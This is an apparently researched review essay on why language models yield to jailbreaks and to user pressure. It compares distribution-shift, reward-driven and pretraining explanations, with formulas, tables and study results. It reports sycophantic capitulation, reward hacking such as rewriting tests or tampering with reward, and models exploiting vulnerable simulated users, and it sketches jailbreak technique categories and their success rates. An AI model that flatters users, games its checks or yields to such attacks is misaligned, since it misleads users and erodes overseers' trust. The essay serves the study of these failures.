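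Shida and colleagues also argue that developers can't cover every combination of techniques in training. Sixty techniques make 1,770 pairs and 34,220 sets of three, which supports their argument. But some systems resist combinations well. In July 2026 the research non-profit FAR.AI built attacks from more than 60 documented techniques and tried 1,500 of them on each of four leading models. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. It is very unlikely that Anthropic and OpenAI trained on all those combinations, so their safeguards must also work on attacks they weren't built on. The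 test doesn't show how much of that protection comes from the model and how much from the filters around it.

### Did the model learn the wrong rule?

The account so far assumes that the model learned a sound rule for refusing but doesn't apply it to every input it should. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* makes the stronger claim that the model never learned the intended rule, and instead learned to refuse in response to a narrow proxy, some feature that happened to accompany harm in the training prompts. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that differs from the intended one but produces the right behaviour in training and the wrong behaviour elsewhere.

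The post considers only blatant cases, such as a request for instructions to make a nerve agent. A model trained on much of the internet has learned that people disapprove of answering. No rater marked such an answer as good, so the training signal was right. Developers also have strong commercial reasons to fix the problem. Having ruled out ignorance, bad feedback and lack of effort, the post concludes that the model understood the rule but acts on something narrower. It argues against the hope that capable models will absorb human values by default because training text is full of them. If that were so, "don't help people cause obvious serious harm" should be among the easiest lessons to learn.

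The weakest step in the post's argument is its claim that jailbroken models apparently know that what they are doing is bad, which would make jailbreaking more than a failure of robustness. A model can know something when asked directly but fail to use it when the same material is presented in another form. The models that Mou and colleagues tested often misjudged whether an answer was safe, which suggests that the knowledge itself may depend on the format. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, however, and newer ones may judge better.

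The proxy variant predicts that if a model refuses in response to some surface feature, that feature should also trigger refusals in harmless text. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found this in models fine-tuned to resist prompt injection (instructions planted in the text a model reads). Inserting one word associated with attacks into a harmless prompt made the fine-tuned model reject it, while the original model still answered. The comparison is good because it tests the same model before and after the defence training. But training a model to ignore planted instructions is different from training it to refuse harmful requests.

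This evidence also brings the proxy variant close to the installed view. Defence training created words that make these models refuse, and an adversary can use those words to trigger refusals. The formula above can still hold for harmful compliance, since a model with a crude proxy may never comply with harmful requests more often than its helpful-only counterpart.

### Deceived models and played characters

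A commenter on the post objected that being fooled doesn't show that someone has bad values. The commenter cited *Ender's Game*, a novel in which a boy destroys a planet because adults have told him he is playing a simulation. Another participant replied that the boy acts on a false belief, whereas jailbroken models know that the request is bad. We would call someone unethical if they were talked into a murder they knew was wrong.

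A third commenter answered that a significant number of jailbreaks do rely on false beliefs. The attacker tells a story in which helping would be the right thing to do, and the model can't check it. The commenter considered such a model gullible but not misaligned. The commenter also took the success of moral appeals as evidence that the model has absorbed some morality, because these appeals can only work on a model that responds to moral values.

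This is a good reply for jailbreaks that use a story, but not for encodings or strings of apparent nonsense, which contain no false premise. The commenters didn't know how common each kind is, so they couldn't say what share of jailbreaks the reply covers, though one believed that existing collections of real jailbreaks could be used to find out.

The same commenter also questioned whether a language model as a whole can be called aligned. A model can play many characters, each with its own aims, and safety training shapes the default assistant. When a jailbreak makes the model play another character, the assistant still has good values but is no longer the one answering. Alignment would then be a property of individual characters, as left-handedness is a property of individual people.

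The post's author accepted much of this but replied that safety still depends on the whole model. Alignment by default requires a good character to be easy to train and to remain dominant even when users try to displace it. The author took jailbreaks as strong evidence against the second condition and weaker evidence against the first, since some jailbreaks work without any change of character. The commenter agreed about the second. For deciding whether to deploy a model, the author's argument is stronger, because harmful instructions are equally dangerous whichever character provides them.

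### Safeguards have become harder to defeat

If jailbreaks come from gaps in coverage, sustained work on those gaps should make attacks harder, and for some systems it has. The UK AI Security Institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart between 2024 and 2025, using requests related to biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the first using a publicly known vulnerability. Jailbreaking the second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new universal jailbreak. The institute has still found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, and in February 2026 it announced an automated technique that produces them for the best-defended systems.

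Robustness improved most where developers concentrated their effort. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the institute's testing team, describes one model that took about five hours to defeat on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful topics. More capable models were hardly any safer in data from a public attack competition, where capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies says that some people had expected smarter models to recognise attacks without special training, but that there is no sign yet that this is the main cause of the gains.

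These figures fit the distribution-shift view but can't confirm it. Between the two systems' releases, companies improved safety training, added monitors that check conversations as they happen, and fixed reported jailbreaks faster. A filter that blocks answers about pathogens adds hours to an attack even if the model behind it is as easy to jailbreak as before. Filters can also explain the difference between topics, since the institute notes that some monitors cover only one category of misuse. Quick successes against models with public weights don't confirm the view either, since users can easily remove the trained refusals as well as the filters.

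Tests on a model without its filters are more informative. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that refusals on its set of cyber jailbreak tests rose from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, and credits new training techniques. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes jailbreak tests run without the production safeguards. Half the prompts in the fixed tests came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers quite unlike those in its training.

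OpenAI designed, ran and reported these tests itself. It also acknowledges that attacking models wrote the fixed prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, which lowers the earlier models' scores and exaggerates the improvement. Even so, the newly trained model's success against attackers held out of training suggests that it did more than memorise known attacks.

That still doesn't decide between the distribution-shift and installed views, because resistance to jailbreaks would rise whether better training extended protection to inputs that earlier training missed or removed a bad habit that earlier training had taught. The UK institute also reports that its universal jailbreaks extract answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. The formula predicts this result when r falls to zero and the model returns to its helpful-only level. But if an unguarded model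 already answers nearly everything, an installed weakness could add little, so the comparison wouldn't reveal it.

### Ordinary pressure still works

The distribution-shift view is weakest at explaining attacks that use fluent conversation. Shida and colleagues collected typical success rates for several kinds of attack, and the strangest inputs are not reliably the most effective. Encoding a request works 5% to 15% of the time and assigning the model a role works 10% to 20% of the time, but approaching a harmful request over several turns of conversation works more than 70% of the time. Nonsense strings found by automated search work over 80% of the time, although the newest models resist them better. These rates come from different studies of different models, so the ranking is rough. But if attacks worked because their form was unfamiliar, conversations in plain English shouldn't succeed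 so much more often than encoded requests.

A defender of this explanation can answer that a long conversation may be unfamiliar to safety training even if every sentence in it is ordinary, particularly if most safety examples are single requests. One commenter in the forum discussion offers some support, observing that a carefully tuned jailbreak becomes much less effective after paraphrasing. This suggests that success often depends on the exact wording as well as on the argument. The answer would be more convincing if somebody had measured how common such conversations are in the safety data, because without this a defender can call any successful attack unfamiliar.

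Capitulation is harder still to explain as distribution shift. "I don't think that's right" is an ordinary thing to say, and a model that has correctly named Canberra as Australia's capital needs no safety data to keep its answer. If the objection merely took the model outside its training distribution, one would expect scattered errors, with the model sometimes answering Sydney, sometimes Melbourne, and sometimes repeating Canberra with misplaced doubt. A gap in training coverage doesn't explain why a model would reliably switch to whichever city the user prefers.

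## The case that models yield because yielding was rewarded

A model that reliably switches to the user's answer may do so because training rewarded it for agreeing. Raters sometimes prefer a response that agrees with the user. A reward model fitted to their choices then scores agreement more highly, and optimising against those scores makes the model agree more often. This would explain why the model's errors match the answer the user prefers.

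The idea came before most of the evidence. Cotra (2021) warned in a blog post, *Why AI Alignment Could Be Hard with Modern Deep Learning*, that training on human judgements might produce work that appeals to evaluators but is wrong. Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, then found that models tended to side with users who stated a view in introducing themselves, on politics or philosophy for example, and that larger models did so more. They suspected that human preferences were the cause. The RLHF models they tested were trained only to be helpful, so safety fine-tuning can't have caused the sycophancy in some of the earliest measurements.

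### What raters reward

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed the same behaviour in five commercial assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When the researchers challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

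To see whether raters were responsible, they had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of a public Anthropic dataset on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more empathetic. A regression on these labels correctly predicted the rater's choice for 71.3% of pairs it hadn't seen, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though not always the best. Truthfulness also improved a response's chances of being chosen, and no single feature changed those chances by more than about 6%.

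The preference for agreement is real but small, and it may be even smaller where agreement would do harm. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model grade how far each response in three preference datasets agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the preferred response in a pair was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one.

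| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets the most common result was a tie. These figures are evidence against the idea that raters like flattery, except perhaps in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions. But a reward model can still learn to favour agreement even if raters make no mistakes, a possibility Bhattacharjee and colleagues also mention. If users are right most of the time, agreeing with them usually deserves a reward, and the model can learn from this to reward agreement even when the user is wrong.

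Raters make mistakes, especially on hard questions. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and compared persuasive responses that endorsed them with responses that corrected them. Crowd workers without internet access tended to prefer a correction that explained the error, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise. Claude 2's reward model scored the sycophantic response higher than an explained correction 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions, and higher than a bare correction 95% of the time overall. The 95% figure is probably due in part to length and detail, which the bare corrections lacked. Each sycophantic response was also the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, which made it harder to beat.

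### How optimisation multiplies a preference

Even a slight preference among raters could have a large effect on a model if optimisation amplifies it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse this mathematically in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*.

They begin with the standard goal of RLHF, which is to earn a high reward without drifting too far from the starting model (usually one that has already been through SFT):

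maximise: average reward − (1/t) · KL(tuned model ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. The tilt strength t sets how much movement the reward can buy. For a given prompt, write P₀(y) for the probability that the starting model gives response y, and R(y) for its reward. The best possible tuned model is then a tilted copy of the starting model:

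P(y) = P₀(y) · e^(t·R(y)) / Z

Tuning multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the response's reward. Dividing by Z then makes the probabilities sum to one, where Z is the average of that factor over the starting model's responses. Real training only approximates this.

Now let g(y) be any measurable feature of a response, such as its length or whether it agrees with the user. Shapira and colleagues' first theorem gives the exact change that tuning makes to its average:

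average of g after − average of g before = Cov(g, e^(t·R)) / Z

The covariance, taken over the starting model's responses, is positive if responses with more of the feature tend to have larger reward factors. Agreement with a false claim therefore becomes more common exactly when it is over-represented among the starting model's high-reward responses.

If a response either agrees or corrects, the formula becomes simpler. Let p be the starting rate of agreement, and let m₁ and m₀ be the average of e^(t·R) among agreeing and correcting responses:

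change in agreement = p · (1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's false claim 20% of the time, agreeing earns a reward of 1.0, correcting the user earns 0.5, and t is 2. Then m₁ is e², or 7.39, and m₀ is e¹, or 2.72. Z is 0.2 × 7.39 + 0.8 × 2.72, or 3.65. The change is 0.16 × 4.67 / 3.65, or about 0.20, so tuning roughly doubles the rate of agreement, to 40%. The table shows the results for other values.

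| Agreement before tuning | Reward for agreeing | Reward for correcting | Tilt strength t | Agreement after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2 | 40% |
| 20% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 4 | 65% |
| 20% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.3% |

When the rewards are swapped, as in the third row, tuning makes the model *less* sycophantic. Agreement rises or falls with the reward gap, so RLHF does not inherently favour it.

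In the last row the starting model is nearly certain to correct the user, and tuning barely changes that. The odds of agreement grow by the same factor as in the first row, e^(t × gap) or about 2.7, but they start so close to zero that they remain close to zero. A model can be sure of the answer to a neutral question and still lack this protection, because p is the rate for the prompt that includes the user's claim or objection. A model that names Canberra every time when simply asked may already waver once a user objects.

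Under the formula, tuning also can't raise agreement from zero, because optimisation multiplies a tendency that the starting model already has. The reward-driven view therefore depends on an earlier stage of training to produce that tendency. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy already present when reinforcement learning on Claude 2 began, which they took as a sign that pretraining and SFT had contributed. Some later measurements suggest that preference optimisation adds little to the existing sycophancy.

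### Weak and strong optimisation

When t is small, e^(t·R) is close to 1 + t·R, so the condition reduces to a comparison of averages in which agreement rises if agreeing responses receive a higher mean reward than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues call the difference the mean reward gap. This gap is the most practical part of the theory because anyone with a reward model and some sample responses can measure it before training starts.

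Under strong optimisation, a few exceptional responses can outweigh the average. Suppose every agreeing response earns 1, while nine corrections in ten earn 0 and the tenth earns 3, so that corrections average only 0.3. With t at 0.5, agreement rises from 20% to 23%, as the difference in averages predicts. With t at 2, it falls to 4%, because the tilt puts nearly all the weight on the corrections that earn 3. Conversely, a reward model that favours corrections on average may give very high scores to one rare kind of agreement, and strong optimisation will then make that kind of agreement common.

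This helps explain a mixed result in Sharma and colleagues' work. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise arguments that the user liked and to repeat a user's mistakes about who wrote a poem. But when they used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses from a helpful-only model, the chosen responses deferred less to suggested answers and repeated fewer of the mistakes about poems. The covariance can have a different sign when the starting model and prompts are different. Because the theory allows either result, it can't explain them unless someone measures the gap first, which Shapira and colleagues later did.

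### From biased choices to a biased reward

The reward gap itself comes from raters' choices. Reward models usually assume that the probability of a rater preferring one response depends on the difference between the two rewards:

probability of preferring y to y′ = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(y) − R(y′)))

It follows that the reward difference equals the log-odds of the raters' choice. The gap of 0.5 in the worked example corresponds to raters who choose the agreeing response 62% of the time. This modest preference is enough to double the rate of agreement.

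Only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one can create a gap in mean reward between the two kinds. Shapira and colleagues define the raters' bias as the average log-odds over these comparisons, and prove that it has the same sign as the gap if the reward model can fit the raters' choices exactly. If the reward model can't, the gap is still positive as long as the bias is large compared with the fitting error.

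Even if raters choose agreement in most comparisons, tuning may not favour it, because log-odds give heavy weight to near-unanimous choices. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses beat the corrections 60% of the time, and the tenth, an outrageous one, wins only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are about −0.09, so tuning would slightly favour correction. Surveys that count how often raters side with agreement, such as the one by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, can therefore get even the direction of the effect wrong.

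Hiring more raters does not remove the bias either, because averaging cancels errors that differ from rater to rater but keeps a leaning that they share. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) offer the hypothesis, for which they have no data yet, that raters under strain come to favour warm, validating responses. If many raters work under similar strain, this preference would survive averaging and enter the reward model.

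Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. Some may reward a supportive tone even when they don't share the user's belief, while others may share the user's misconception and choose the response that matches it. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be strongest when the person who writes the prompt also judges the answers. Among the datasets compared, the preference for agreement with invalid claims was largest in Chatbot Arena, where people judge answers to their own questions. This is weak support, because the datasets also differ in their raters, instructions and topics.

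### The GPT-4o rollback

A larger, less deliberate test of the idea came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become flattering and too ready to agree. Its post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback. A second post, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), added that the update had introduced a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

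A thumbs-up comes from the person who wrote the prompt, so rewarding it is close to the arrangement that Shapira and colleagues expect to be worst. The episode is only suggestive evidence, because OpenAI changed several things in the same update, thought that each might have contributed, and published no comparison with only the new signal removed. But it does show that a company can noticeably shift a model's sycophancy by changing what it rewards, even in a product that had gone through safety training long before.

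However, preference training doesn't inevitably make models highly sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models, most of them commercial, nearly 3,300 prompts designed to draw out unwarranted agreement. Before adding any information about the user, they found sycophancy rates ranging from 0.18% to 47.88% across the models. Developers presumably trained all of these models on preferences of some kind, so the details of that training must matter a great deal.

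### Testing the mechanism

Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' test set, in versions where the user suggests an answer or challenges the model's. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate, then scored them all with three public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average than those generated for accuracy. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an answer than suggested one, and the larger reward models did no better than the smallest.

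That is a large share for questions that mostly have a right answer, though these reward models scored correction higher on the remaining 60% to 70%. Some prompts are poor tests, such as one where the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. The two instructions may also have produced different writing styles, so part of the gap could come from higher scores for an encouraging tone. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and didn't control for length or sentiment.

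They then checked whether the gap predicts the effect of optimisation. They split the prompts by the sign of the gap, sampled several responses to each from a separate model, and kept the one the reward model scored highest. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the gap favoured agreement and fell on the others. This is not very surprising, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and chose the responses. But the test does show that responses written on instruction are a fair guide to those a model produces by itself.

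That model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before, as the theory predicts if the prompts with a positive gap outweighed the rest. But this comparison covers only one pair of models, and we can't tell from it which preferences were responsible.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a more direct experiment, changing the reward and retraining a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They used reinforcement learning, with another language model as judge in place of human raters. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness or social harmony, they did one run with a grading guide that emphasised the value and another with a guide that emphasised its opposite. The instructions for writing the guides didn't mention sycophancy, but the guide for social harmony included an instruction to reward responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

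After 1,000 training steps, the model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time when the guides emphasised the values and 36.9% when they opposed them. The rate was higher with emphasis for all 20 values. The gap grew with optimisation, as the theory predicts, from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 1.7 after 500 and 3 after 1,000. But 3 points is a small gap, and the researchers had selected these values because they seemed likely to produce one. With 20 values chosen at random, the effects went in both directions. The experiment shows that the mechanism exists but gives no reason to think it is usually strong.

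### A penalty for agreement

If the gap is the cause, developers can subtract it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops tuning from increasing sycophancy. It lowers the reward of any response that agrees with a false claim by

λ = (1/t) · ln(m₁/m₀)

or by nothing, if that number is negative. In the worked example λ is 0.5, which makes the two rewards equal and leaves agreement at 20%. Of all the models that are no more sycophantic than the starting model, the one this produces is the closest to what ordinary RLHF would have given, so it should keep most of RLHF's other benefits.

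The penalty only holds sycophancy at its starting level of 20%. It also requires a developer to know which claims are false and to detect agreement reliably, which is difficult when a response agrees by omission or through framing. A model trained against a faulty detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with their penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted a similar agreement signal from the reward and found that selecting high-scoring responses then produced less sycophancy.

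### Cheating on tasks

Sycophancy of this kind is one form of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. Another is cheating on a task, such as rewriting a program's tests so that they pass instead of fixing the program. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, place the two at opposite ends of a scale, because sycophancy exploits surface features that raters happen to like, while rewriting tests interferes with how the work is checked.

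A user can exploit a model that seeks approval just by expressing a wish or some displeasure. A model that cheats on tests is unreliable, but its cheating gives a hostile user no obvious way to manipulate it. The remedies also differ, because a test program that passes bad work needs better checks, whereas a reward model that favours agreement may be reproducing its raters' preferences faithfully.

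The two may still be connected, because habits learned from one reward can spread. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models trained on easily discovered forms of reward hacking sometimes went on to tamper with their own reward, and that standard safety training didn't prevent it. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) reports that models that learned to cheat in real coding environments also behaved badly in safety tests and in realistic tasks where they acted as agents.

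Anthropic then applied ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts. The models behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks. More varied safety prompts worked better. So did telling the model during training that the cheating was acceptable, which stopped the cheating from spreading to other behaviour. The reward created the problem and safety training did not fully remove it, as the distribution-shift view would predict. The narrow safety training did cause one harm itself, by making the remaining misbehaviour harder for a developer to notice.

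### When safety training comes first

Developers can also apply safety training first and reward approval later. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, took 11 chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and trained them further to satisfy simulated users. Half of the users were "gameable", meaning that they rewarded advice that pleased them at the time and harmed them later. The measure was how much more harmfully a model treated these users than the others. There were three settings:

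- a therapy chatbot, whose instructions state which users are vulnerable;
- a general chatbot that gives advice about risky behaviour, where the model has to infer from a user's style that they want validation;
- a general chatbot that discusses politics, where the model can tailor its opinions to the user's.

In the therapy setting, larger models exploited users much less (the rank correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84), but in the advice and political settings they exploited users more (+0.81 and +0.72). Eshuijs and colleagues then changed the advice setting step by step until it resembled the therapy one. Telling the model that it was a therapist was enough to remove the correlation, but the result came close to the therapy one only after they also stated the users' vulnerability and removed the differences in writing style. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit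 warning, but also to be better at noticing and exploiting a hint.

The effect of model size reversed between settings, although the paper's title credits safety training with effects in both directions. The only evidence on safety training comes from the therapy setting, where two 7-billion-parameter base models became far more exploitative than chat models of the same size. Comparing base and chat models doesn't isolate the effect of the safety data, but the result suggests that some part of post-training protects a model against a bad reward in that setting. Nobody has run the same comparison in the settings where larger models did worse.

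The protection probably arises because, in this kind of training, the model learns only from responses it generates itself. Each run produced about 3,000 responses, half of them for gameable users, so a harmful response with a one-in-10,000 chance would probably never have appeared, and training could not have reinforced it. Similarly, in the last row of the worked example, a model with almost no tendency to agree hardly changes.

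The protection has limits that are hard to predict. The Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all began the therapy runs with no measurable exploitation. The 4-billion model stayed at that level for half of its training, but its exploitation then rose sharply and ended above that of the two smallest models. Benchmark scores for jailbreak resistance did not predict exploitation in any setting. A low sycophancy score predicted less exploitation in the advice setting (−0.87), but was not a reliable predictor in the other two. All the users and judges in these experiments were language models, and a second model often disagreed with the one that supplied the rewards.

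### Which preferences are to blame

The reward-driven view supports the claim that post-training can strengthen a habit of yielding and explains how, but it doesn't show that safety data is responsible. The evidence points instead to data that teaches a model to please people. Sharma and colleagues analysed only comparisons of helpfulness, and the human judgements behind Claude 2's reward model also covered only helpfulness (an AI judged harm). Perez and colleagues found sycophancy in models that had no safety training. OpenAI traced the GPT-4o episode partly to ratings from ordinary users.

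Safety comparisons might even have the opposite effect, since many reward refusing the user. There could be exceptions, such as safety data that favours apologetic or soothing replies and so teaches a model to placate people. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest a less direct route, in which workers who rotate between labelling disturbing material and ranking ordinary answers carry the strain of the first job into the second. Safety work would then distort the helpfulness data even if none of the safety examples were at fault.

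A developer could use the mean reward gap to test whether safety data increases the reward for agreement. They would fit one reward model to helpfulness comparisons alone and another to the same comparisons plus safety ones, then score the same agreeing and correcting responses with both. If the gap in favour of agreement is wider with the second model, the safety data has contributed to it.

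## The case that the tendency was there before preference tuning

According to Shapira and colleagues' formula, preference tuning multiplies a tendency to agree that the starting model already has, so the tendency must come from an earlier stage. The inherited view is that the model picked it up from human writing, in which people often give way. Forum users apologise and change their answers when corrected, support staff agree with annoyed customers, and students accept what their teachers say. A model that predicts such text well learns to expect a concession after an objection. Conceding is often reasonable, because an objection is some evidence of a mistake, but the model may also concede when the objection is false, and an adversary could then exploit a habit that safety training did not create.

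Instruction data, the example conversations that developers use for SFT, is another possible source. If the example answers are warm and rarely contradict the user, the model learns that manner before any rater compares two responses. The source matters because a tendency learned from human text should appear in the base model, whereas one learned from instruction data is a product of post-training, even if preferences played no part in it.

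### Sycophancy at each stage

The most detailed evidence comes from *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), which used three existing tests to measure sycophancy at every released checkpoint of SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion). A checkpoint is a saved version of a model from one point in its training.

SycEval measures the share of exchanges in which a model switches from a correct answer to an incorrect one when given a rebuttal. The model answers 500 maths and 500 medical questions, and another model writes rebuttals in favour of a wrong answer. The rebuttals range from plain disagreement to claims of expertise, false arguments and invented citations. Each rebuttal appears once after the model's answer and once before the question, so the test covers both capitulation and deference.

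The opinion test uses questions written by Perez, Ringer and colleagues, in which users introduce themselves and state a view. A model that agreed with users as often as it disagreed would score 50%.

ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy, or excessive care for a user's self-image. Its prompts include requests for advice, statements that rest on doubtful assumptions, and Reddit posts by people other readers judged to be in the wrong. A language model checks whether each reply validates the user emotionally, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing.

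The table gives the scores in percent. The last column gives the scores after a further round of reinforcement learning for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, and after a merge with an earlier checkpoint for SmolLM3.

| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference optimisation | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttals (SycEval) | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
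| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Social (ELEPHANT) | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

After SFT, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference optimisation. Preference optimisation raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five. Yang and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is largely in place by the end of pretraining and SFT, and that preference optimisation has a smaller, inconsistent effect.

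That is a fair reading of the averages, but three of the four increases came from OLMo 3, whose score rose on all three tests, so preference optimisation may matter more in some recipes than in others. The 92% figure also understates the change on the opinion test, where a neutral model scores 50%. Tülu 3 was 34.8 points above neutral after SFT and 42.0 after DPO, so by the end of SFT it had reached only 83% of the DPO model's margin above neutral.

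### Which kinds were there from the start

The base models scored 59% to 78% for yielding to rebuttals but 41% to 53% for social sycophancy. SFT lowered the rebuttal score in every model and raised the social score by 27 to 35 points. So the claim that sycophancy comes from pretraining fits yielding to rebuttals much better than it fits flattery and reassurance.

People's answers to ELEPHANT's requests for advice also suggest that the reassuring manner comes more from instruction data than from ordinary human writing. Crowd workers validated the user in 19% of their answers and avoided direct guidance in 19%. OLMo 3's base model validated the user in 47% of its replies and avoided direct guidance in 59%, and after SFT these figures rose to 84% and 89%. The base figures are rough, because Yang and colleagues discarded incoherent replies, which left between 15% and 48% of the total, depending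 on the model and the kind of prompt. Accepting the user's framing is different, since the base models already did it in more than 90% of their coherent replies to requests for advice, and the crowd workers did it in 63% of their answers.

Even the high rebuttal scores call for caution, because in half of the exchanges the prompt for base models labelled the space for the second reply "Revised Answer", which suggests that the answer ought to change. The tuned models got no such hint. The opinion scores of about 72% may not show deference either, because when a text opens with someone's biography and views, the next answer is likely to match those views, whoever is supposed to be speaking.

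The fall in rebuttal scores at SFT also comes entirely from the maths questions. On medical questions, the models yielded more often after SFT, although the rise for OLMo 3 is small enough to be due to chance.

| Yielding to rebuttals (%) | Maths, base | Maths, after SFT | Medicine, base | Medicine, after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 65.6 | 37.0 | 66.1 | 86.0 |
| OLMo 3 | 76.8 | 46.9 | 84.1 | 86.7 |
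| Tülu 3 | 54.6 | 27.6 | 61.2 | 79.6 |

One possible explanation is that SFT made the models better at arithmetic, so they could rework a problem and find the error in the rebuttal. Medical questions can seldom be checked this way. If this explanation is right, SFT made the models more likely to give in to rebuttals, but their improved arithmetic hid this on maths problems.

SmolLM3 has an extra checkpoint between the base model and SFT, taken after a stage of training on reasoning. Its overall rebuttal score at that point was only 24.5%. SFT then more than doubled the score to 53.4%, a rise that doesn't show up when only the base and SFT models are compared.

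The largest increase in OLMo 3's opinion score came after preference optimisation. SFT added 8.0 points and DPO added 2.2, while the final round of reinforcement learning added 11.7. Among other things, that round rewards chat replies that another model grades highly, so a reward could have caused the rise even though the preference data did not. Tülu 3's final stage added only 1.5 points, so reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect.

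Averages also hide opposing changes within social sycophancy. On the Reddit posts by people in the wrong, DPO made OLMo 3 validate the writer more often (88% of replies, up from 74%) and give less direct guidance. But it also made the model accept the writer's framing less often (71%, down from 88%). The ELEPHANT summary score includes only the change in validation.

### Scoring the training data

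To find which data might be responsible, Yang and colleagues looked for a direction inside each finished model that corresponds to sycophancy. They took 450 opinion questions and ran each through the model twice, once with the answer that agrees with the user and once with the other answer. The average difference between the two internal states gives the direction, v. They then ran samples of the training data through the model and scored each example by how far its average internal state, a, lies along that direction:

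score = (a − μ) · v

Here μ is the average over all the sampled training data, so an example that scores zero is typical of that data.

As a check, they steered each model along its direction while it answered 20 prompts that invite flattery or false agreement. A judge's sycophancy rating, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 23 to about 50 for SmolLM3 and from about 22 to 42 for Tülu 3, but only from 27 to 28 for OLMo 3. The direction is therefore least trustworthy for OLMo 3, the model in which preference optimisation seems to matter most.

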